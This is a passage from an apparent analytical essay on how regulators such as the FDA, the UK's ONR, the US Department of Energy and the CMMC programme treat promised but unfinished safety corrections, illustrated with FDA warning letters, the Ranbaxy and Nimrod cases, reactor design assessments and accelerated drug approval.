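| 14 minor ones, and escorts for visitors | 15 | 95 | No, because contractors may not defer escorts |
| 14 minor ones, and ordinary users lack multi-factor authentication | 17 | 93 | No, because the gap costs 3 points |
| 15 five-point ones | 75 | 35 | No |

The minimum score of 88 doesn't affect this contractor's result. The contractor scores at least 93 if it may defer all 15 requirements, and if even one of them can't be deferred, it doesn't qualify at any score. The minimum matters only to contractors with more gaps, because it prevents anyone from deferring more than 22 minor requirements.

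The quality of the 15 plans makes no difference to the score either. A reader who knew only that the contractor had "met 95 requirements and planned the rest" could not tell whether it scored 95 or 35. Companies often report their progress as the share of measures completed, but readers can learn little from that figure unless they also know how much risk the missing measures leave.

### Does an all-or-nothing status ignore real progress?

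A contractor that misses only one 5-point requirement scores 105 and gets no conditional status, while one that misses 22 1-point requirements scores 88 and gets it. The first contractor has done more work and could reasonably feel cheated. It may also have spent a year on the requirement it missed and be a month from finishing. If unfinished work never counts, a firm has some reason to do easy projects before long, difficult ones.

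The Pentagon has also criticised the programme. On 13 July 2026 it suspended the second phase, due to start on 10 November, and blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defence work, according to the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, has since said the programme should be more dynamic and focus less on assessments at a single point in time. Industry sent more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause. By late October a task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps for reform, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

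The complaint about single dates has some merit, because a good score in March may be out of date by December. The remedy is to check more often, but even a weekly check would still find that a planned control was missing. The complaint about cost is mostly about who does the checking. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, reports that a companion memo told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside certification at Levels 2 and 3 from new solicitations, and from existing contracts at their next option or administrative change. Contractors must still meet the same 110 requirements. For now they mostly assess themselves, with some government-led assessments, and can still give themselves a conditional status.

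That saves money, but it weakens the evidence behind each status. A company that wants a contract has an obvious reason to mark a partly deployed control as met, although a false claim can bring heavy fines under the False Claims Act. The Cyber AB, which accredits the outside assessors and so has an interest in their survival, told the department that self-assessment had already failed among defence contractors. In *Rulemaking by Memo*, Rishikof and McLaughlin (2026) also question whether the suspension would survive a court challenge.

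The contractor with 105 points has not met one requirement, and that gap could expose the whole network. Meeting the other 109 will not slow down an attacker who gets in that way. The customer needs to know this before sending the drawings. The contractor's progress is also worth knowing, but it can go in a separate entry in the same report.

Suppose the contractor with 15 minor gaps reports a score of 95 on 1 March, along with funded plans for 12 of the gaps and partly deployed fixes for the other 3. On 1 June it reports a score of 104, with 6 gaps left. A customer deciding in March whether to send drawings can use the first score, and one deciding whether to keep working with the contractor can look at how quickly the gaps are closing. A reviewer who wants to give the plans numerical credit can add it in a separate column. If the contractor had instead reported 103 in March, counting half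 a point for each plan and a little more for partial work, neither customer could have told which protections the contractor had in place.

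## How the FDA reads a promise of correction

A drug maker can promise the FDA a correction at several points between an inspection and the closure of the case. Early on, a good promise can help the firm avoid a warning letter, but the agency closes the case only after it has verified the corrections. In many warning letters, the FDA explains why it found a firm's plan inadequate, and because it publishes the letters, anyone can study how its staff read promises.

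### From the inspection to the warning letter

Suppose the inspector at the vial company works for the FDA. The inspection on 1 March ends with a Form 483, a list of conditions the inspector considers objectionable. The agency has not yet decided whether the company broke the law. If the managers promise new ventilation before the inspector leaves, the inspector can note the promise on the form beside the related observation.

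The company then has 15 business days to reply in writing. A reply is voluntary, but in draft guidance from March the FDA (2026) recommends sending one. Staff plan to review on-time replies in detail before deciding what to do next, but they will not ordinarily delay a warning letter to read a late one. If the problem is too complex to answer in that time, the company can send its plan and a date for fuller answers. The agency took comments on the draft until 8 May, according to Covington's *FDA Publishes Draft Guidance on Responding to FDA Form 483 Observations* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *FDA issues guidance on responding to Form 483 observations* calls the draft the first of its kind, though it generally reflects what the agency already expected.

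The FDA will therefore consider a firm's prompt promise of correction, but the promise does not protect the firm in the meantime. The FDA warns in the draft that "partially implemented or promised corrective actions" do not stop it from taking regulatory action at any time.

Under the FDA's procedures manual, staff should generally not send a warning letter if the firm has already corrected the violations adequately. If the firm is still working on the corrections, or has only promised them, staff can generally still send one. In deciding, they consider the firm's compliance history, whether it knew about the violation and left it alone, and how dangerous the product is. They also consider whether the plan covers related products and plants, whether the firm has documented it, whether the dates are reasonable and the firm has kept to them so far, and whether the correction will last. The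 vial company can't change its history with a better plan, but it can start the corrections before staff decide.

The FDA may send a warning letter despite a promise of correction, in part because plant managers may promise fixes that only head office can pay for. It addresses the letter to the highest official it can identify in the corporation, so that top management understands the problem and provides the money. Staff should also consider whether they can reasonably expect the firm to make prompt corrections, so a warning letter is partly a sign of trust. If the violation is deliberate, repeated or likely to injure someone, the agency may go straight to stronger measures.

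The manual's general timetable allows about 30 working days between the end of an inspection and a warning letter, although inspections of human drug plants follow a separate internal agreement. *Inside Warning Letters*, a 2025 study by Li and Gibbs published by the Food and Drug Law Institute, found that the gap averaged 124 days for letters issued since January 2020. At that pace, the vial company would get its letter around 3 July. A firm with a quick repair could finish by then and might avoid the letter altogether, but the new ventilation would still be almost three months away.

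### From the warning letter to closure

A warning letter has consequences that a good reply doesn't remove. FDA staff mark the plant as unacceptable for the products concerned, and the agency may withhold approval of new drugs the firm wants to make there. The firm usually has 15 working days to reply. It has to list each step it has taken or will take, give a completion date, explain anything unfinished, and enclose documents showing what it has corrected. If the reply looks adequate, staff should inspect the plant again promptly after the promised completion date, so at this stage the promise mainly determines when the next inspection happens.

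Generic drug makers that receive a warning letter can ask the FDA for a meeting to get nonbinding feedback on their correction plans. Under FDA's *Post-Warning Letter Meetings Under GDUFA* (2025), the meeting generally takes place at least six months after the firm first replies to the letter. The agency intends to grant one only if the firm has submitted a complete plan and made "reasonable progress" in carrying it out. It doubts that a firm will have made enough progress if it asks around the time of its first reply.

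The case ends when the FDA issues a close-out letter, which may never happen. According to both the manual and FDA's *About Warning and Close-Out Letters*, the agency will not issue one "based on representations that some action will or has been taken". This rule applies to fixes a company says it has finished as well as those it promises. If the vial company writes in October that it has installed the ventilation, the FDA still has to verify this, usually with an inspection.

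For warning letters issued since September 2009, staff should send a close-out letter when the firm has adequately addressed the violations and two conditions hold:

- The firm's reply contains enough information to demonstrate the corrections, or a follow-up inspection finds that the firm carried them out adequately, or other verified and reliable information makes an inspection unnecessary.
- The follow-up inspection, or the other information, reveals no other significant violations.

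The second condition means that a firm can correct everything in the letter and still not get its case closed if the inspector finds something new. Some cases can never close, because the FDA sends no close-out letter if the violation is impossible to correct or the firm has gone out of business. It may also refuse one to a firm that only says it has stopped the activity, or that has only removed claims from a website, because the firm could easily put them back.

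Closure is also provisional. The manual's model letter says "it appears" that the firm has addressed the violations, and that future inspections will assess whether the corrections are adequate and lasting. If they are not, the agency treats the new violations as serious and may act without further notice.

### Four responses the FDA called inadequate

Spa De Soleil, a California maker of over-the-counter skin products, replied to its Form 483 only 11 days after the inspection ended. It promised to complete process validation, a set of closely monitored production runs that show whether a process reliably makes a good product, by April 2026. The FDA objected in a letter dated 8 July, *Spa De Soleil, Inc. MARCS-CMS 728508* (2026), that the firm had sent no validation plans and had not assessed the products it had already sold. More generally, it said the firm had supplied no supporting documents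 or adequate evidence of corrective action.

The same company had reviewed its failed water tests and concluded that the failures had not affected any product. The FDA counted 51 results that the firm had not investigated properly. It said the firm hadn't committed to identifying the microbes it found, and that the review did not address flaws in the water system's design, such as sections of pipe where water can stand. The agency asked for a validation report on the system, with complete test results, produced after the firm had fixed all the design problems, so a promise to fix them would not be enough.

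Spa De Soleil also promised to complete its cleaning validation by December 2026, and reported new programmes for checking outside laboratories and reviewing its products each year. The FDA answered that these commitments resembled ones the firm had made after a 2021 inspection, and described "repetitive failures to follow through". The FDA might have given a firm with a clean record some credit for the same commitments.

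Integrity Partners Group's St Louis plant made drugs on equipment that it also used for non-pharmaceutical products, and it hadn't shown that cleaning removed the residues. The firm's reply to the FDA described in some detail a plan to validate its cleaning by August 2026, more than a year later, including how it would identify the surfaces that were hardest to clean. In *Integrity Partners Group MARCS-CMS 716953* (2025), the FDA objected that the firm had no plan for keeping the equipment clean until then and had not assessed the risk to drugs it had already made. The agency also found the firm's promise to validate its production processes by February 2026 inadequate, because it didn't cover the drugs that the plant would distribute before that date.

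The FDA asked the firm to commit to no longer making drugs on the shared equipment. Stopping may be the only quick protection available to a plant without a working interim measure. The agency also wanted test results for high-risk ingredients within 30 days of its letter.

In July 2025, the FDA sent a letter to Daewoo Pharmaceutical, a South Korean maker of sterile products. Most of the letter consists of commitments the company had made, followed by what they left out. The table gives six of these commitments, from *Daewoo Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd. MARCS-CMS 706371* (2025). The smoke studies in the first row use visible smoke to show how air moves around open containers on the filling line.

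| Daewoo's commitment | What the FDA found missing |
|---|---|
| Repeat the smoke studies | How it would correct the line, when it would do the studies, and which manual tasks they would include |
| Rebuild the filling line with a barrier | Detailed plans, and a risk assessment for products already released in the US |
| Test every container of a high-risk ingredient in future | Tests of finished products made from earlier batches of it |
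| Review old complaints and update the procedure | How sterility testing would become part of handling complaints |
| Write the missing procedures | A full review of its procedures, and an assessment of how the gaps had affected products |
| Review its cleaning practices | An investigation of the effect on products already on the US market |

In four of the six rows the firm had looked only at future production, although defective products may already have shipped. If the vial company's ventilation had been failing for six months before the inspection, the company would have shipped about 1,200 bad vials, and new ducts would not fix those. Daewoo had also agreed to suspend all drug production and had deregistered the plant as a drug manufacturer. These steps dealt with future batches more thoroughly than any of its other commitments, but the FDA still asked for inspection of the samples the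 firm had kept from every batch already in distribution.

Daewoo's letter also suggests how the FDA might judge the lamp inspection at the vial company. Daewoo's staff checked filled bottles by eye, but the firm had no procedure for training them. When it tested them on bottles with known defects, they only had to pick out the defective bottle, not identify the defect. An interim measure that relies on visual inspection needs evidence that the inspectors can see the fault.

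Ava Inc., a drug maker in Illinois, had gone further than the other three by the time it replied. Inspectors had found analysts sharing a login to laboratory equipment, and deleted test files in a computer's recycle bin. Some analysts had run unofficial "trial" tests of drug samples, then repeated the tests and reported the more favourable result. Ava replied that it had tightened access to the files, disabled the automatic software updates that had let users bypass security, trained its staff and written new procedures.

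In *Ava Inc. MARCS-CMS 721180* (2026), the FDA still found the company's response inadequate because Ava hadn't explained how managers would make sure the corrections worked, and hadn't reviewed its past data well enough to show how far the problem had spread. Ava's explanation of the cause was also weak. The company blamed an operator for running an unrecorded trial test, in breach of company procedure. But one of Ava's written procedures called for trial tests and told staff not to treat them as raw data, so retraining that operator would have left part of the cause in place.

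The agency asked for an independent review of all trial tests in the past five years, and for interim controls. It also asked Ava to commit to annual audits by a qualified consultant for at least two years after Ava carried out its plan. The audits would provide the validation that Ava's reply lacked.

### What a response needs to earn credit

Published letters are a skewed sample, because a firm whose response satisfies the FDA may never get one. They are better evidence of what can make a response fail than of what is enough for it to succeed. Still, the objections in these four letters closely match the agency's draft guidance, and together they suggest six things a response should contain. The table applies them to the vial company.

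| Part of the response | What the vial company could send |
|---|---|
| Root cause | Tests that compare particles from the ventilation with particles from the stoppers, and an explanation of why its own quality staff missed the fault |
| Scope | A check of every room with the same equipment, and of all batches sold that have not expired |
| Interim measures | The lamp inspection, with results from a trial using known bad vials |
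| Dated steps | Dates for signing the contract, delivery, installation and testing, with a report to the FDA after each |
| Evidence | The signed order, staff training records and photographs of finished work |
| Test of effectiveness | Particle counts and rejection rates over several months, with a target that the company set in advance |

The root cause comes first because the other parts depend on it. The FDA warns firms against testing only the first explanation they think of, since this can hide the real cause. In its example, one machine was badly cleaned. If interviews show that staff clean several machines the same way, the firm should extend the investigation to all of them and to every drug made on them. To test whether a fix is effective, the agency wants more than routine sampling. The vial company, for instance, already counts rejected vials, and those counts may have failed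 to reveal the fault.

The draft also suggests a summary table in which the firm marks each action "to be initiated", "in progress" or "completed". These categories are coarser than the seven statuses used earlier for measures, and "completed" doesn't show whether anyone has tested the result. The FDA partly makes up for this by asking for a substantive account of progress and of anything that might delay completion. It also recommends that the firm have the response signed by an executive who controls the money and has the authority to carry out the commitments.

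Fifteen business days is short, and a firm that rushes its investigation may settle on the wrong cause. The agency addresses much of this problem by offering to accept a plan and a timetable at first. The interim measures can't wait, because patients will receive vials during those 15 days.

### Ranbaxy's promises, 2006 to 2014

Ranbaxy Laboratories, an Indian maker of generic drugs, sold heavily in the United States. In February 2006, FDA inspectors found hundreds of samples in refrigerators at its Paonta Sahib plant. The FDA later said that many of them belonged to studies meant to show how the drugs kept at room temperature or in harsher conditions. Cold generally slows a drug's decay, so refrigerating the samples could make the drug look more durable than it was.

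The agency sent Ranbaxy a warning letter on 15 June 2006. According to FDAnews, the agency threatened to recommend against approving new drugs from the plant until the company fixed the problems, and said it could refuse entry to the company's products. Ranbaxy replied, and the correspondence continued for two years. In March 2008 inspectors examined another unit at the same site and found what the FDA called "continuing" deficiencies in its quality systems.

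On 16 September 2008 the FDA sent two more warning letters and issued an import alert that blocked drugs from Paonta Sahib and a second plant, Dewas. The agency had found Ranbaxy's responses inadequate, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA Issues Warning Letters to Ranbaxy Laboratories Ltd., and an Import Alert*. The company said it was very disappointed. In Business Standard's *Ranbaxy, Statement on FDA Letters*, it said it had responded to every concern raised over the previous two years and had thought it was making progress.

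The FDA took 27 months to carry out its threat to block imports. Ranbaxy's promises may have contributed to the delay, but the agency also had less reason to hurry because it had some evidence that the drugs were sound. It had tested many products from the two plants between February and May 2006, and the samples met their specifications, officials said at an FDA press briefing in 2008.

The FDA's later measures were much harsher, and its *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* gives the dates. In February 2009 the agency applied its application integrity policy, which it uses when it can't trust the data in a firm's applications, to Paonta Sahib. In December it sent a warning letter to a subsidiary's plant in New York State. By early 2010 it was calling Ranbaxy's attempts at company-wide corrections inadequate, according to PharmAsia News' *Corrective Actions "Inadequate," U.S.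 FDA Warns Ranbaxy; Threatens Seizure And Injunction* (2010).

In January 2012 the government filed a consent decree against Ranbaxy, a settlement that becomes a court order once a judge approves it. Under the terms described in the Justice Department's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*, the company could not make drugs for the US market at certain plants until they met US standards. It had to hire an outside expert to review those plants and withdraw any application that contained false data. Unlike Ranbaxy's earlier promises, the decree also set penalties for falling short. The company faced damages of $15,000 a day for continuing violations, according to The Hospitalist. If it missed certain deadlines, it would give up any right to 180 days of exclusive sales on several generic drugs.

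In May 2013 Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felony counts as part of a $500 million settlement, according to Citeline's *Ranbaxy’s $500 Million Settlement Includes Criminal Penalties*. The charge of selling adulterated drugs rested on inspections in 2006 and 2008 (Skadden, 2013), so two years of replies to the first inspection had not protected the company from prosecution over it. The FDA then used the decree to stop production for the US at two more Indian plants, Mohali in September 2013 and Toansa in January 2014.

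Ranbaxy is an extreme case because it involved fraud. The Justice Department found backdated tests and test data for samples that had never existed. A reviewer who gives credit for documents has little protection against a firm that invents them, so the decree relied on outside experts and auditors. The FDA asked Ava for an independent investigation for the same reason, although it has not accused Ava of anything on this scale.

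A verified correction can also fail later. In March 2017, Sun Pharma, which had taken over Ranbaxy, received permission to restart production at Mohali. In 2023, the FDA wrote to the company that a new inspection had found significant violations.

### Slow close-outs

Firms that correct their faults may wait a long time for the FDA to confirm it. Li and Gibbs, of a Washington law firm, examined 3,678 warning letters and found close-out letters for 431 of them, or 11.7%. The figure in 2011 was 17.8%. Closing a letter took 486 days on average. If the vial company received its letter on 3 July and waited that long, its case would close on 1 November of the following year, 13 months after it finished the ventilation.

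These figures cover every kind of product the FDA regulates, so they are a poor guide to drug plants. The agency's tobacco centre sent about a third of the letters, but even if it closed none of them, the rate for the rest would be below 18%. Some of the other letters were too recent to close, and some concerned violations that no firm could correct. The average also excludes firms that are still waiting, so the typical wait is probably longer than 486 days. But closure can be quick. FDA's *Amy Lightner MD MARCS-CMS 682593* (2025), dated 6 May 2025, closed out a warning letter that the agency had sent to a doctor six weeks earlier.

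Serebrov (2015) made the same complaint in *Those close-outs the FDA promised?*, counting 14 close-out letters to drug companies in almost a year, against 81 to medical device makers. Li and Gibbs attribute the low rate partly to firms that never finish their corrections and partly to the FDA's limited resources and competing priorities, and they expect little improvement after recent staff cuts. The number of new letters is also rising. Reed Smith's *FDA inspections in 2025* (2025) counted 327 between 1 July and 3 December 2025, 73% more than in the same months of 2024.

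The manual sets a target of 65 working days for sending a close-out letter, but the period starts only when staff have the information they need to decide. For most plants that is after a follow-up inspection, so the target doesn't limit how long they wait for the inspector. Meanwhile, a firm that has spent millions on repairs looks the same to hospital buyers as one that has done nothing, and it may still be unable to get new drugs approved. That weakens the incentive to finish early.

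Relaxing the rule would be a poor remedy, because the FDA would then be closing cases on the word of firms like Ranbaxy. The agency would do better to inspect sooner, or to close more cases on other verified information, as its manual allows. A firm can already ask the FDA to post its reply beside the warning letter. The FDA could also publish the date a firm reported finishing its corrections, marked as unverified. Buyers could then tell a firm that was waiting for an inspector from one that had not finished the work.

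## What may stay unfinished when permission is given

The vial company was already selling its drug when the inspector found the fault. Other regulators find unfinished work earlier, when a firm asks for permission to build a reactor, start up a nuclear plant or sell a new drug. Few large projects are complete in every detail at that point, so the regulator has to decide which gaps can wait.

### Open items in a safety case

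Suppose the operator of a small research reactor claims in its safety case that the reactor can shut down safely even if one of its shutdown systems fails. It argues that either of two independent systems can shut the reactor down, and includes test results for the first. The second is installed but hasn't been tested. The missing test is an open item. An honest operator lists it in the safety case, along with the claim that depends on it, the person who will do the test, the test date, and the measures that will protect people until then.

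The assessor has to work out what depends on the missing test. The reactor can probably shut down, since the first system works, but the operator hasn't shown that the reactor could still shut down if that system failed. The assessor can refuse permission until the operator has done the test, or approve only some steps, such as training staff and bringing in equipment but not loading fuel. The assessor can also approve full operation because the operator has a plan to test the second system by a certain date.

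Under the partial approval, the reactor can't have the accident in question even if the operator never does the test. Under the plan, people living nearby depend on the operator keeping its promise, and on the first system not failing before then. Refusal protects them best but can also do harm, for example if hospitals need the isotopes the reactor would make.

### How Britain assesses a reactor design

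A company that wants to sell a new type of reactor in Britain usually asks ONR to assess the design before anyone applies to build it on a particular site, a process called Generic Design Assessment (GDA). According to ONR's guidance for applicants, *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), GDA is voluntary and takes about four years if the company submits good documents on time. ONR assesses designs this early because changing a drawing is much easier than changing a half-finished plant.

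Some matters are usually still unresolved at the end. ONR sorts them by how serious they are and who is able to resolve them:

- A *GDA Issue* is an unresolved matter that the regulators judge to be significant but resolvable. Someone, normally the designer, has to resolve it before ONR could consider allowing any construction that affects nuclear safety.
- A *resolution plan* is the designer's statement of how it will address a GDA Issue, and by when.
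- An *assessment finding* is a matter for the company that eventually builds and runs the plant. ONR generally records one when the designer's case is sufficient for now but will need more evidence later.

An assessment finding isn't necessarily a fault. The evidence may depend on the site, on choices the operator hasn't made, or on equipment that no manufacturer has designed in detail. The height of the sea wall, for example, can't be settled until someone chooses a site. But an unconvincing analysis of how the core stays cool after a pipe breaks would probably be a GDA Issue.

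For a complete design, ONR then has the usual three choices. If it finds a significant and unacceptable shortfall, it does not accept the design. If it is satisfied, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation, which lasts ten years. If it is largely satisfied but GDA Issues remain, it can issue an interim confirmation that lists them. ONR expects to do this only in exceptional cases.

A designer can also ask ONR to assess only part of a design, such as one module of a reactor that will have several. ONR may assess the module and publish a statement of its views, but it won't accept the design without examining how the modules affect each other. It won't assess some parts on their own. A control system alone, for instance, doesn't give inspectors enough context to judge whether a plant would be safe.

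### What an interim acceptance is worth

An interim acceptance means ONR is confident that someone could build and operate the design safely on a suitable site. The resolution plans make that confidence reasonable while significant safety questions are still open. ONR will consider an interim acceptance only if it finds the designer's plan for every GDA Issue credible. A designer who can't say which analysis or design change would settle an issue has given ONR little reason to think it can be resolved. ONR counts the plan only as evidence about whether the design is likely to become safe.

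An interim acceptance doesn't allow the designer to build anything. Even after a full acceptance, the operator needs a site licence and ONR's specific permission before construction can start. None of the documents ONR issues at the end of a GDA is legally binding. The designer mainly gains a better sales pitch, because future owners know which questions remain and ONR won't re-examine the settled parts unless something changes. The regulatory shield is thin, and ONR's confidence in a resolution plan doesn't by itself expose anyone to the risks of living near a reactor.

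ONR gives full acceptance only after it has closed every GDA Issue. If it accepted the design earlier and let the designer resolve the issues during construction, the builder might already have poured concrete around a part that needs to change. The owner, having borrowed billions, would also have a strong reason to argue that the existing part was good enough. ONR therefore assesses the answers to GDA Issues in the same depth as the original submissions.

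### The UK EPR and the AP1000

Two designs have been through this process with an interim stage: the UK EPR, from the French companies EDF and Areva, and the AP1000, from the American company Westinghouse. Both received interim acceptance in December 2011. ONR could grant the EPR full acceptance only after EDF and Areva had addressed all 31 issues, according to ONR's *Reports detail assessment of new reactor design issues* (2013). ONR's *New Nuclear Reactors* (2017) describes the AP1000's longer assessment.

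| Design | GDA Issues | Full acceptance | Time since interim acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK EPR | 31 | December 2012 | About 1 year |
| AP1000 | 51 | 24 March 2017 | About 5 years and 3 months |

The gap is weak evidence of which design was better. Westinghouse stopped work on the assessment in 2011 and resumed in 2014, when the developer NuGen was planning to build three AP1000s at Moorside in Cumbria. The work itself took almost three years. ONR had judged the 2011 resolution plans credible, and they may well have been technically sound, but they made no progress while Westinghouse had other priorities. Westinghouse had to revise them when it resumed the assessment. A reviewer who predicts completion dates from the quality of a plan can easily overlook this kind of delay, because it has nothing to do with engineering.

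The delay put nobody in danger, since no one could build an AP1000 in Britain in the meantime, but it made the remaining work harder. ONR warns that after a long pause a designer may face newer standards, and may have changed the design in ways that affect parts ONR has already assessed.

ONR formally closed none of the 51 issues for almost five years, then closed all of them between 14 October 2016 and 21 March 2017. The number of closed issues therefore didn't reflect the work Westinghouse had been doing for most of the second half of those five years. Westinghouse sent ONR around 600 documents, answered around 500 questions and paid about £11.5 million for ONR's time. But ONR didn't formally close an issue until it had approved the final assessment report. Before that, the inspector responsible had to convince a panel of managers that Westinghouse had answered every question and supplied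 adequate information.

Some work remained after closure. While closing the 51 issues, ONR recorded 112 new assessment findings, which brought the total for the AP1000 to 708. The chief nuclear inspector wrote that Westinghouse had made "sufficient progress" on each issue to complete this phase. Much of the remaining work did need a site or an operator. But a regulator under pressure to finish could close a difficult issue by recording the unresolved part as a finding for someone else to address. ONR's panel gave some protection against this by discussing whether the proposed findings were suitable before it agreed to close an issue.

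For the UK EPR, ONR prescribed 17 points in construction by which the operator had to resolve particular assessment findings. The operator's own schedule had four such points, and the mismatch was unhelpful. ONR now lets the operator propose the dates and discusses them when it agrees the construction schedule. This is more practical, but ONR has to notice if the operator leaves every difficult finding until the end. The AP1000's findings never came due at Moorside, because NuGen's owner, Toshiba, gave up the project in 2018.

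### Before and after start-up

The US Department of Energy owns laboratories, weapons plants and waste facilities that contractors run on its behalf. These are real plants with radioactive material nearby, unlike a reactor design. The department's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), an order approved on 5 August, covers facilities where an accident could have serious effects beyond the immediate work area. A team must carry out a readiness review before a new plant can start, or before a plant can restart after a major modification, a shutdown of two years, or a shutdown that the department ordered for safety reasons. The team normally spends a week reading documents, a week on site interviewing staff and watching them work, and a week writing its report.

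The team puts each finding into one of two classes. A *pre-start finding* is a deficiency that the contractor must correct for operations to be safe when they start. A *post-start finding* needs correction to deal with longer-term concerns or a programme that could deteriorate. The official who approves start-up may do so only when three things are true:

- the contractor has resolved every pre-start finding;
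- any compensatory measures, the department's term for interim measures, are in place;
- the contractor has approved plans for correcting the post-start findings that remain.

The order refers to the department's standard on readiness reviews, DOE-STD-3006-2010, for criteria to separate the two classes, but it doesn't make the standard compulsory. An older handbook contains a checklist, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Appendix 11 Prestart and Post-Start Determination Criteria for Operational Readiness Reviews* (1996), that shows how such criteria can work. The reviewer starts with ten screening questions, such as whether the issue involves a safety system or has come back after earlier repairs. If any answer is yes, the reviewer moves on to six questions about impact, including whether losing the item would prevent a safe shutdown or reduce the margin of safety, and whether operators would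 have less than ten minutes to respond. If any of these six answers is yes, the contractor has to fix the problem before start-up.

Suppose a team finds two problems at a plant that repackages radioactive waste. A fire pump doesn't always start, and the training database doesn't warn managers when an operator's qualification is about to expire. The faulty pump reduces the margin of safety on the first day, so it is a pre-start finding. All the operators are currently qualified, so the database can't cause trouble until a qualification lapses. The database problem can be a post-start finding if a supervisor checks the expiry dates by hand every month until the contractor repairs the software.

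Earlier editions of the standard specified what a plan for a post-start finding should contain. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Action Tracking/Closure Methodology* (1995), a page of the 1995 edition, required the contractor to describe the interim risks and the actions that would reduce them to an acceptable level before the final correction, and to justify going ahead. A contractor that had to write this down for the fire pump would probably find that it had no good argument, which may be the requirement's most useful effect.

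Unfinished work can also prevent the review itself. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Summary* of the principles in the 2000 edition, the number of open items when the department's review began had to be small, and every area had to be complete enough for the team to evaluate. A contractor with no radiation protection programme would leave the team nothing to evaluate in that area, so the contractor could not list the programme as an open item unless the programme would be in place before the review ended.

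The system has two weaknesses. First, the order names no later approval that depends on closing the post-start findings. The contractor handles them through its ordinary process for managing issues, so once the plant is running, only continued supervision makes the contractor repair the database. A contractor that is behind schedule therefore has a strong reason to want findings labeled post-start. Second, the department has recently given contractors more control over that label. Under the previous order, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024), a senior department official or a delegate approved restarts after long shutdowns or substantial modifications at the most hazardous plants. For plants on the department's own sites, a senior official of the contractor now approves most of these restarts, and the contractor carries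 out the review.

The department must still agree to the plan for each review, and reviewers may not assess work they are directly responsible for. But the company that profits from an early restart now sorts the findings. This approach suits minor restarts, where a department review might cause delay with little benefit. It is harder to justify for a major modification, because the modified equipment has no operating record and the contractor's engineers are likely to trust their own work.

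### The Nimrod's open hazards

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, had led the official review of the accident, published in 2009.

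BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, drew up the aircraft's safety case with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review included in *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books. People involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

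BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" when it handed over its work, according to the extract from the review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups overlap, so together they make up less than 70% of the hazards. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around the hot pipe, was in both.

The review found that BAE Systems misled its customer and QinetiQ at handover meetings in 2004 into thinking it had finished the task properly, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. For many of these hazards, the reports contained only a vague recommendation of further work. The project team and QinetiQ then signed off the work, although QinetiQ had not read the reports. The project team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated the fire risk in H73 as tolerable.

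Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*). The review held BAE Systems, the project team and QinetiQ responsible. It concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk, and that the ministry could then have dealt with it and avoided losing the aircraft.

The share of open hazards alone doesn't explain the failure. The AP1000 had 51 open issues and hundreds of assessment findings, but ONR had published the issues, judged how serious each one was, and stopped anyone from building the reactor. The Nimrod stayed in service throughout, so its open hazards were present on every flight, and the people who signed didn't know how many there were.

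The unclassified hazards should have worried them most. An assessor can reasonably leave a minor hazard open, but nobody knows whether an unclassified hazard is minor. Classifying the Nimrod's hazards would no doubt have shown some to be trivial, and it didn't require grounding the fleet, which has drawbacks in wartime that an assessor must take seriously. An assessor who receives a safety case like this one should ask for the full list of open items before reading the summary, and should treat every unclassified item as serious until someone has examined it.

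### Selling a drug before the confirming trial is finished

The FDA normally approves a drug after trials show that it helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. For serious diseases, it can grant accelerated approval on weaker evidence, such as a scan showing that a tumour has shrunk, if that result is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company can then sell the drug, but it must also run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit exists.

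The argument for this is strong when patients would otherwise die. A cancer drug that extends life by a year can't help someone who dies before the trial ends. But if the drug doesn't work, patients suffer its side effects for nothing, and some pass up a treatment that would have helped.

Companies have often finished the trials late. In September 2022, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals the FDA had granted since 1992 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of those 104, at least one trial had passed its original planned completion date. Four drugs had trials that were five to almost twelve years late. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

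These figures describe the system before Congress changed it, and two thirds of the unfinished cases were not late by this measure. A trial can also run late for innocent reasons, for example when a disease is rare. But the approval itself makes the trial harder to finish. Once patients can get the drug from their own doctor, fewer want to join a trial in which they might receive something else. The company also has less reason to hurry, since it is already earning money from the drug and the trial might end the sales.

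A bad result didn't end sales quickly either. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial, published in 2019, found no benefit. In 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval, but the company contested this, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023, more than three years after the trial was published.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, or within a set time afterwards. By the date of approval, the agency must also set conditions for the trial, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. The company must report its progress about every six months. The FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval if the company doesn't carry out the trial with due diligence or if the trial fails.

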